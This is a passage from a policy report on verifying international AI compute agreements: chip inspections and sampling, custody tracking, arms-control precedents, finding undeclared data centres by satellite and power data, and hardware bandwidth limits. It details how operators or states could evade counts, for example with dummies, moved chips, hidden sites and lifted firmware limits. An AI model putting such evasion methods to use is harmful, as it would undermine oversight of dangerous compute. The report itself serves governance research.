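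Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors examine labels for signs of tampering and probe the equipment to confirm that it works. One way to test a server is to disconnect it from the network, give it a calculation whose answer nobody could have prepared, and time the response. An empty case would return no answer, and a much weaker chip would take too long. For stronger proof of identity, they suggest powering on sampled chips and having each identify itself with a cryptographic attestation. Without cryptography, the verifier has to rely on photographs of each chip's random marks taken at the baseline visit, as with seals.

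### What an inspector can and cannot see

Different examinations answer different questions, and the more revealing ones cost more.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking and reading labels | Number of racks and trays, stated model, serial numbers, extra cables | Dummies and moved labels |
| Timed test calculation | A working chip of about the right speed is present | Which individual chip it is, and any hidden functions |
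| Weighing a tray | Parts are missing or added | Substitutes of equal weight |
| X-ray imaging | The layout inside a chip's package | What the circuits do |
| Cutting a sample open | Whether the circuits match the manufacturer's design | Altered chips outside the sample, and very small changes |

X-rays are useful for recognising today's AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that large amounts of high-bandwidth memory distinguish these chips from other processors. This memory sits in stacks beside the main processor, and an X-ray of the package would show them. It would not show whether somebody had altered the processor to bypass a limit on its speed.

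A laboratory can find an alteration of that kind only by destroying the chip: it removes the casing, strips the circuits layer by layer, photographs them under an electron microscope and compares the pictures with the original design. Destroying 300 chips at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3 per cent of the value of a 100,000-chip cluster, and would probably expose a change made to 1 per cent of the cluster's chips. If the factory altered every chip, testing a handful would be enough. However, the verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the design, which is among the manufacturer's most valuable secrets, and some alterations change a transistor's chemistry without changing its shape. Ansari cites a scheme of four assurance levels for AI audits that puts destructive hardware testing in the highest level, which the scheme's designers consider "not yet technically and organizationally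 feasible".

None of these examinations reveals what software a chip runs, so a chip that passes every test can still run forbidden code later. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), data-centre inspections would probably need chips that log their activity to detect unauthorised training. An operator might doctor those logs. The count itself is evidence only that the chips were in the building on the day of the inspection.

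### Chips that move between visits

Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips in each of two halls but has secretly sent 5,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors visit the first hall on Monday and find it full. On Tuesday night the operator moves 5,000 of those chips, with new labels, to the second hall, and on Thursday the inspectors find that hall full too. The inspectors sampled each hall properly and drew the right conclusion about it for that day, but they failed to detect that a quarter of the declared chips were missing.

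Two teams could visit the halls at the same time, one in each, or a single team could photograph the chance marks on 300 randomly chosen chips in each hall and look for repeats. Each of the 5,000 travelling chips has a 3 per cent chance of being in each sample, so on average four or five would appear in both. The chance of at least one repeat is about 99 per cent if the operator cannot change the marks.

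An operator can also remove chips after one visit and return them before the next. A 29-day training run on 10,000 H100s would fit easily between visits held every 90 days on a published timetable. Visiting on random days makes such an absence harder to hide, but inspectors need many visits to detect it reliably. If they choose four days a year at random, they have a 29 per cent chance of visiting during a given 30-day absence. The chance rises to 64 per cent with 12 visits and 99 per cent with 52. These figures assume that the operator cannot bring the chips back between the announcement of a visit and the start of the count. Seals and cameras are cheaper than weekly visits because they cover the days when no inspector is present.

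Avellar and Grunewald propose bringing the chips to the inspectors instead. The verifier picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office, where staff check them for swapped labels and replicas. Removing a chip is routine work. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. A chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country, but it may not have been in its declared building, since a hidden site an hour's drive away could meet the same deadline. The method therefore suits export controls better than a treaty whose members might hide chips on their own territory.

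### From the factory to the rack

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a chip factory could check whether its declared output is plausible. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

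Tracking a chip means keeping a chain of custody through fabrication, packaging with memory, testing, assembly into servers, shipping and installation. At each handover, the number of chips sent should equal the number received. If a packaging plant sends out 10,000 chips and the server builder installs 9,940, the builder has to account for the other 60. The easiest way to hide the diversion of working chips would be to report them as faulty and scrapped. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have supervised and certified its destruction. It also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and lets inspectors watch.

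Paper records alone are weak evidence of custody. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, because people can forge them and chips often pass through distributors to scattered small resellers. The evidence is much more convincing when inspectors count the chips at both ends of a shipment and seal the crates in transit.

A register that covers most chips would also make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that such a run is less efficient than one in a single cluster, so it needs more chips in total, which a cheat would have to smuggle or manufacture. The paper also warns that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so an operator could add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and cross a threshold unnoticed.

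### Precedents from arms control

The closest model for watching the gates of a data centre is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one former missile plant on the other's territory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, after the 13 years the treaty allowed.

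The inspectors stayed outside the plant and checked only departing vehicles big enough to carry a relevant missile. At Votkinsk, according to the Federation of American Scientists, railway wagons carrying missiles passed through an American X-ray machine called CargoScan, which showed whether the missile inside was a banned type. The later START I treaty also used simple equipment. The U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists weight sensors, infrared and magnetic sensors, measuring rods and tape measures, none of which requires cryptography.

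AI chips are harder to detect at a gate than missiles because they are much smaller. A missile needs a railway wagon, but a chip on its circuit board fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search every bag, bin and delivery van. Moving 1,000 chips past a staffed gate in rucksacks would still take many trips, and guards could catch the courier on any of them.

The treaty's equipment also caused disputes. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* recounts the "Votkinsk missile crisis" of March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan was ready for use and a missile left the plant while they argued. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance what happens when a scanner isn't working.

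New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, relied on short visits instead of permanent teams. Each side could make 18 inspections a year with 32 hours' notice. Wasil and colleagues see it as a suggestive model for data centres because the inspections were few, highly structured and centred on counting hardware, such as the warheads on a deployed missile. START I also let inspectors confirm that no undeclared item of the kind under inspection was present, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*. Chip inspectors need the same right, because an operator might hide extra chips among declared ones. They would also need more than 18 visits a year to inspect 100 data centres often, since that number would allow only about one visit to each site every five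 and a half years.

The IAEA, which applies safeguards at more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, keeps accounts of nuclear material. The opening stock plus arrivals minus departures should equal the closing stock, and inspectors check whether it does. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they can be counted and an honest account should balance exactly. Plutonium in powder or solution has to be measured, and a 1 per cent error on 1,000 kilograms is 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

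In Iraq, balanced accounts did not rule out a secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA failed to detect the programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because its early safeguards concentrated on inspecting facilities mechanically. The agency now uses a much wider range of information about each state. Chip inspections would likewise need to be combined with methods for finding undeclared data centres.

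### Secrets, sites and refusals

Operators have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. The layout of a cluster can reveal how a company trains its models, and a military data centre may hold state secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, because states believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure.

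For a simple count, much of the conflict is avoidable. Inspectors can follow escorts along an agreed route, leave phones and other electronics outside, and use cameras that the operator examines before they leave. Staff can cover cables and screens while leaving the chips and their labels visible. Arms-control inspectors accepted similar limits, and the INF teams learned what they needed without going inside. However, the operator could hide chips under the covers, so inspectors must be able to measure any covered object large enough to contain them, or lift part of its cover.

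The number of sites is a harder problem. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites would need checking too. If 100,000 chips are in one building, a team can check a random sample of 300 in a couple of days. If the chips are divided equally among 100 buildings, inspectors would have to visit about 95 of them to check a random sample of the same size. The visits would have to happen at nearly the same time if lorries can move chips between sites. Keeping a permanent team as large as the one at Votkinsk at each of the 100 sites would take 3,000 inspectors.

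Several proposals would therefore put the chips in fewer places. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres where they are but move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into shared, monitored buildings. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a similar result could be reached through the market, by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. Either policy would reduce the work of inspection, but it would also make small companies and universities dependent on somebody else's building. Scher and Thiergart argue that verification depends on where the chips are, and that ownership and access can remain widely spread.

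However sites are arranged, inspectors cannot do their work if a state refuses them entry. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Wasil and colleagues warn that even a state that agrees to a visit may use the time before it to conceal violations. The usual remedy is a challenge inspection, which one state can demand at short notice when it suspects another of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but no state requested one in its first 25 years. If a state refused an inspection, other governments would have grounds for suspicion and perhaps for sanctions, but they would not learn where the chips were.

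### How ready these methods are

Assessments of feasibility broadly agree on the technology.

| Source | Inspecting and counting | Registers and custody |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | High feasibility, under 1 year; joint monitoring of gates, under 2 years | Register of owners and locations: high feasibility, under 1 year |
| Wasil and colleagues | Expertise exists, but nobody has settled which standards to require | No rating for a register on its own |
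| Ansari | Deployable now | Register near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research |

The sources differ most clearly on the register. Scher and Thiergart expect governments could set one up within a year, while Ansari places it a step behind inspections. This is partly because they define it differently. Scher and Thiergart describe a rule that operators must report their chips to a central regulator. Ansari's category covers a chip's whole life, from factory to destruction, and includes chip-identification techniques that still need research. On inspections, Ansari mainly considers whether the method exists, whereas Wasil and colleagues also consider whether inspectors would know what to check.

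These ratings assume that inspectors get in, and Scher and Thiergart call that access politically difficult. They also give little indication of how well a count would withstand a determined cheat. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but their main concern is smuggling by companies. Even there, the Supermicro indictment alleges that stickers and empty cases defeated an audit. A state would have more time, better replicas and control of the building. No published trial has measured how often inspectors would notice a good dummy, so the value of *d* in the sampling formula remains a guess.

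## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

A register and a chip count cover only the data centres that an operator declares. A verifier who suspects there are others has to find them without access to the site. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat.

### Traces of a large site

Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so the power and cooling equipment both grow with the number of chips. Power usually arrives over high-voltage lines at a substation, which lowers the voltage. Heat leaves through chillers or cooling towers, whose fans usually stand on the roof or beside the walls. Most sites also have rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group finds and measures AI data centres, the combination of cooling equipment,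 generators and a substation distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds that AI data centres use exceptional amounts of power in a small volume, so the cooling equipment can look too big for the building.

Construction leaves traces for months, from cleared land to foundations, steel and roofing. Deliveries may also leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs records for chip imports that far exceed the needs of a region's declared sites, and Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment.

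### From chips to megawatts

Epoch AI converts chips into power in two steps. It takes the power of the AI servers and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment. It then multiplies the result by a factor for cooling and electrical losses at peak load, normally 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip including its share of the server. Each H100 therefore needs

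1.3 kW × 1.14 × (1.2 to 1.4) ≈ 1.8 to 2.1 kW.

Newer chips use more power, and some are rated at 1,200 watts or above. For servers not made by NVIDIA, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's own power by 1.74 to include the servers and other computing equipment. It based this factor on the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 racks. With cooling also included, a 1,200-watt chip would need 2.5 to 2.9 kW.

| Chips | Site power, H100s | Site power, 1,200-watt chips | Comparable load |
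|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8–2.1 MW | 2.5–2.9 MW | A large hospital |
| 10,000 | 18–21 MW | 25–29 MW | A cement works making 2 million tonnes a year |
| 100,000 | 180–210 MW | 250–290 MW | An aluminium smelter making 150,000 tonnes a year |

The industrial comparisons assume about 100 kilowatt-hours per tonne of cement and 14,000 per tonne of aluminium. Scher and colleagues also compare the largest AI sites with smelters and note that the transmission lines to such plants are visible even in public satellite images.

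Power is a rougher guide to computing speed, because some chips do much more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the speed of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the equivalent of 199,000 H100s for 237 MW, or nearly 1.8 times as much computing per megawatt. Scher and Thiergart cite a figure that efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a cluster of a given speed would need about a quarter of the power after three years, so a search for sites above a fixed power threshold would miss more computing every year.

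### How well outside searches have worked

The best-documented public search is Epoch AI's catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, which listed 75 sites in August 2026. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The earlier Epoch figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered 15 per cent of frontier AI chips. Not all of the missing capacity is secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and says there are many sites below 100 MW that it may have missed.

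Once the researchers have located a site, they can estimate its size quite well by counting the cooling units, measuring the fans and comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At one Google building in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit implies almost the same capacity. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true demand would then usually be between 71 and 140 MW, enough for roughly 48,000 to 94,000 H100s.

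Errors can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, although a single one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

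These results are little evidence of whether outsiders could find a secret site, because the researchers usually had a lead. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and found the buildings by recognising a design they had seen in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch but good for following construction. For example, images of a known site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, showed unfinished foundations less than three weeks before the developer announced that the steel structures were complete.

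In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images, which comes closer to a real search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s, but if Clymer's figures include cooling, the boundary is nearer 5,000 H100s by the calculation above.

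The boundary exists mainly because of cooling equipment. Above 5 to 10 MW, operators tend to use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are rare on small buildings. At about 1 MW, they can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, and they give no false-alarm rate. That rate would matter a great deal in a national search. If a classifier scanned a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads. The paper cites an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide.

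### Permits, heat and grid data

In the United States, operators normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits can give the number of generators and the capacity of each. The owner's identity is often harder to find. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. For most of the proposals, local officials had signed secrecy agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* cites Meta operating as "Wildcat LLC". Permits would be less reliable evidence if a government were hiding the data centre, because it would also control the permit office.

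Images can reveal when a site departs from its permits. xAI had permission for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 there in April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Infrared images can also show whether equipment is running. At a 50 MW building in Vineland with a reported start date of October 2025, SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* found that the cooling units installed across the roof were giving off no heat. SynMax used a drone, which would need access to the airspace in another country. Satellites avoid that problem. SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image showing the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Texas. But that data centre was mining bitcoin, and its heat alone would not have distinguished it from an AI site.

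Grid data can also make other facilities look like data centres. A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but bitcoin mines, telephone exchanges and some factories also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, averaging 75 MW each. Getting the data requires help from the utility or, as Wasil and colleagues note, espionage. An operator could also avoid the grid by generating its own power, and Scher and Thiergart point out that naval reactors already produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other work for AI training.

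### Finding a building and finding AI chips

Even a confirmed data centre may contain no AI chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that non-AI work accounted for more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity. Satellite images don't show what is under the roof, although pictures taken during construction may show where the racks will go. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from the owner's recent chip purchases, assuming that chips start work about three months after their sale. This works for Google or Microsoft, but not for an unknown owner with smuggled chips.

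A verifier therefore needs further evidence, such as delivery records, an informant or an inspection. Outside observation can greatly shorten the list of buildings to inspect. If a state refuses access to one of them, the verifier still knows the building's location and approximate power supply, which is more than it would learn if the state refused to answer a general question about hidden chips.

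### Sites designed to stay hidden

A state that expects satellite surveillance can try to hide its data centres. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined an extreme case in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a seabed cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that it would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 steel pods.

An underwater data centre would be very hard to detect once running. If 200 MW of heat entered a stretch of water 100 metres wide and mixed to a depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Underwater microphones might detect the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

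An undersea data centre would be difficult to build unnoticed. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them are suitable for the power cables it would need, and monitors can track their movements. Repairs would also attract attention. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand.

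Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary-looking factory is a more likely hiding place. Either would be easier to maintain, and deliveries to a factory would look routine. The site would still have to shed its heat, but a river could absorb much of it. The 200 MW from such a cluster would warm a river flowing at 500 cubic metres per second by only about 0.1 °C. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

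### Whether to track chips or search for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips. They consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s likely to be detectable, but expect that a state that already had the chips could hide clusters of 5,000. The servers in such a cluster would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of existing data centres have enough power to house one. They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. If states had to reveal every medium-sized data centre, they would expose classified government networks, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart also favour tracking chips because few factories make AI chips, fewer than 20 by their estimate.

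Searching from outside is useful because chip tracking depends on the cooperation of manufacturers, owners and governments. Wasil and colleagues class satellite observation as a "national technical means", a method that one state can use without another's approval. Satellites can keep observing a country after its government has expelled inspectors, and they can observe states that never joined an agreement. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its visits. A treaty could strengthen the method by forbidding interference with it, as the START treaties did.

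Searching may also find chips that were sold before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of these would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, which limits how much computing anyone could be hiding. If searches could reliably find sites with more than 10,000 chips, an operator with a million chips would have to spread them over at least 100 sites to hide them all. Scher and Thiergart recommend using both methods. They differ from advocates of searching mainly over how much a verifier should rely on it, and the published evidence supports their caution for sites with far fewer than 100,000 chips.

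Splitting chips among small sites makes them harder to detect from outside, provided that the sites can train a model together. If 100,000 H100s were split among 20 sites, each site would need 9 to 10 MW including cooling, close to the limit of what Clymer's classifier can detect. With 100 sites, each would need about 2 MW and look much like an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept a 30 per cent increase in cost to split a training run among 20 sites. Chip tracking would still work in principle, because missing chips would show up in the records wherever they were installed.

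More sites give the verifier more chances to find one. If each of 20 sites has an independent 20 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one is 99 per cent. For 100 sites with a 2 per cent chance each, it is 87 per cent, but at 0.5 per cent each it falls to 39 per cent. The true figures would probably be lower, because a disguise that works at one site is likely to work at the others. However, a very scattered network would probably need many accomplices, and Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblowers could therefore still expose it.

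## Hardwired bandwidth limits and fixed sets of chips

An operator who scatters chips among many small groups can train a large model only if the groups exchange data fast enough. A verifier can therefore try to control the chips' interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data they can exchange per second, as well as the chips themselves. Most proposals divide chips into pods, which are groups with fast internal links and slow links to everything outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found limits on bandwidth or delay in five.

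### Why training needs fast links

In a large training run, many pods each hold a copy of the model and process different data, an arrangement called data parallelism. For each batch, a pod calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates how to adjust that weight. The pods normally average their gradients before starting the next batch, because otherwise their copies would drift apart. Every few seconds, each pod therefore sends out a set of numbers as large as the model and receives another set of the same size.

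Developers can also split the model so that each pod holds a few consecutive layers. In this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, each pod passes activations to the next. Activations are the intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word). This can take much less traffic than exchanging gradients, but the activations for a single token still consist of thousands of numbers.

Text inference needs far less bandwidth than training. Once a model is in a pod's memory, the user's tokens go in and the model's tokens come out, and each token is a number identifying an entry in a fixed vocabulary. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which considers data centres in orbit, estimates that a handful of racks could serve a model with a trillion weights, and assumes 8,000 racks for training a model of that size. In its inference example, memory speed limits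 the chips before the network does.

### Wiring, fuses, firmware and fixed sets

People use "bandwidth limit" for several arrangements that an operator would have to defeat in different ways.

- A wiring limit means that no fast path out of the pod exists. The manufacturer may have built the hardware without fast external ports, or the operator may have connected the pods only with slow cables. Missing ports are hard to add, but anyone with access to the hall can replace a cable.
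- A fuse limit disables a path that does exist. The factory burns microscopic fuses inside the chip, and no software can restore them.
- A firmware limit is a setting in the firmware, the built-in program that controls a device's hardware. Anyone who can change the program can lift the limit.
- A fixed set is a group of chips made or wired so that they communicate fast only with one another. It restricts which chips can work together, and a manufacturer could enforce it with wiring, fuses, firmware or a combination.

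A burnt fuse that cuts the signal to a port disables the port, but if the fuse only stores a setting that the firmware reads when the chip starts, altered firmware could ignore it. An inspector cannot tell from the outside which kind of fuse a chip has, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's design and some chips to take apart.

Firmware limits usually depend on cryptography as well. Chips with secure boot reject altered firmware by checking the manufacturer's signature, so an attacker who can forge that signature can remove the limit without touching the hardware. Nvidia introduced a limiter on cryptocurrency mining on its gaming GPUs in February 2021, but it failed on the first model in March 2021 and on most of the range by May 2022. A state operating the chips would have ample resources and physical access. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS,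 warns that manufacturers do not typically build commercial on-chip protections to resist an attacker with both.

### How chips in a fixed set recognise one another

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, introduced the fixed set in a January 2024 working paper. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes two mechanisms for limiting the uses of American-designed chips. The paper's subtitle presents such mechanisms as a way to exempt chips from export controls. A government could allow the sale of powerful chips if it knew buyers could not combine them into a large cluster.

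*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fixed set would work. Gabriel Kulp was also the lead author of the RAND paper. The manufacturer assembles the chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only to the others in the pod. A hardware root of trust, a protected component on which the system's other security checks depend, guards the connections. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as new firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

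Whether this design needs keys depends on how a chip distinguishes chips in its pod from chips outside it, which O'Gara and colleagues do not specify for fixed sets. A serial number sent over the link would not be enough, because an outside chip could send the same number. The usual solution is a challenge, in which one chip sends a random number and the other returns an answer that it can calculate only with a secret key. A fixed set with ordinary detachable cables would need something like this.

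O'Gara and colleagues do specify keys for a related design, the adjustable cap, which lets a regulator raise or lower the number of partners a chip may have. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, which other chips check using public-key cryptography or something similar before they exchange data. For both designs, they also suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and giving the decryption keys only to permitted partners. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but its direct links to other chips would probably need their own.

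A fixed set with keys could still work if public-key cryptography failed, because the factory can give the chips shared secrets before shipping them. If all 128 chips in a pod held the same secret, an attacker who extracted it from one chip could admit any number of outside chips. The factory could instead give every pair of chips its own secret, 8,128 in all. An attacker who broke into one chip could then impersonate only that chip, but either version would fail if every key were published.

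A manufacturer can fix a set of chips, or pod, without cryptographic keys by soldering the chips to shared boards or connecting them inside a tamper-evident enclosure with no fast port to the outside. The chips do not need to authenticate one another because only members of the pod can reach them. The wiring limit applies to the pod as a whole, and this is the only form of fixed set whose assurance comes entirely from hardware and inspection.

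Repairs are difficult in either case. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a pod of 128 loses six or seven annually. O'Gara and colleagues list a secure way to replace broken chips as an open question. With keys, somebody must have the authority to enrol a new chip, and that person could also enrol a chip from outside the pod. With permanent wiring, a technician has to open the enclosure to replace a chip. If the operator leaves failed chips in place instead, the pod would have only about 110 working chips after three years.

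### The American export threshold

The United States has already used a bandwidth limit as a legal criterion. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China through its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The strictest controls applied only to chips that met two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for bandwidth. According to *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) by the American law firm Arent Fox, the bandwidth criterion covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. This rate included traffic in both directions but excluded traffic to working memory. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* lists a lower category in the same rule, which began at 150 GB/s.

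The words "programmable to have" mean that a limit the buyer could lift with software does not count. A chip capable of 700 GB/s would still be treated as a 700 GB/s chip if its firmware held it to 500 GB/s.

Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market. The A100 exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s, and its replacement, the A800, did so at 400 GB/s. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the threshold. The company later reduced the H100's link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and sold that version as the H800. The cuts barely changed the processing speed relevant to AI. A chart in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga) shows the same processing performance for the A100 and A800.

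A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the bandwidth criterion because it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as the chips the rule covered. The bureau also wanted to simplify the calculations for exporters. Under the new rule, a total processing performance of 4,800 was enough to put a data-centre chip in the strictest category, however slow its links were. A second new criterion, performance density, was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to reach the same total. Export Compliance Daily reports that an official gave the same reason.

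Later experience supports the bureau's judgement. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was competitive with the leading models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. Cutting the H800's bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s did not prevent large-scale training. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence against limits thousands or millions of times lower.

Burga's 2025 proposal would bring back bandwidth limits as one way to qualify for easier exports. A company in certain countries could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, which could include fixed sets and bandwidth limits. Burga would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might get round any such mechanism. This is a serious concern for a treaty, where the operator may well be such a state.

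### The gap between gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart propose a much lower limit, which inspectors could apply to existing chips by changing the network equipment. They illustrate it with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and trained mostly with pods of 128 H100s. Each pod worked on its own share of the data.

The model has 405 billion weights and therefore 405 billion gradients. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, these take up about 810 GB, and Scher and Thiergart use a figure of 812 GB. A training batch took 6.2 seconds. To keep up, each pod would have to send and receive

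812 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

For inference, they start from the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A 17-bit number can distinguish 131,072 possibilities, so 17 bits are enough to identify any token. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read in about 5,000 tokens per second. In proportion, a pod of 128 would read 40,000, which requires

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

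A model writes more slowly than it reads because it produces its answer one token at a time. As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculate how much text entered each pod during training, when the chips ran at full speed on batches of 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens each.

| Traffic for one pod of 128 H100s | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients during training, each way | 812 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
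| Text read during inference | 40,000 tokens per second | 85 KB/s |
| Text written during inference | 8,000 tokens per second | 17 KB/s |
| Text read during training | 131,072 tokens every 6.2 seconds | 45 KB/s |

Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as the busiest text inference. Divided among 128 chips, the gradient traffic is about 1 GB/s per chip in each direction. An A800 could carry about 200 GB/s each way, which helps explain why the export threshold had so little effect on training. Traffic inside a pod is much heavier, so slower links did hinder training somewhat, but they were still far too fast to keep pods from working together.

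The gap is narrower for pipeline parallelism. In Llama 3.1 405B, the activations for one token consist of 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. Training sends a similar amount back, so each token requires about 31,000 times as much traffic as sending its 17-bit entry number would. Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator trying to evade the limit would design a model with fewer activations, and they treat the gap as at least 1,000-fold.

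### A limit of one megabit per second

Scher and Thiergart estimate that training methods that communicate less could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second (MB/s). To allow for such methods, they set the limit at 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 kilobytes per second (KB/s), in each direction. This is about 1.5 times what text inference needs and about one hundredth of what low-communication training needs.

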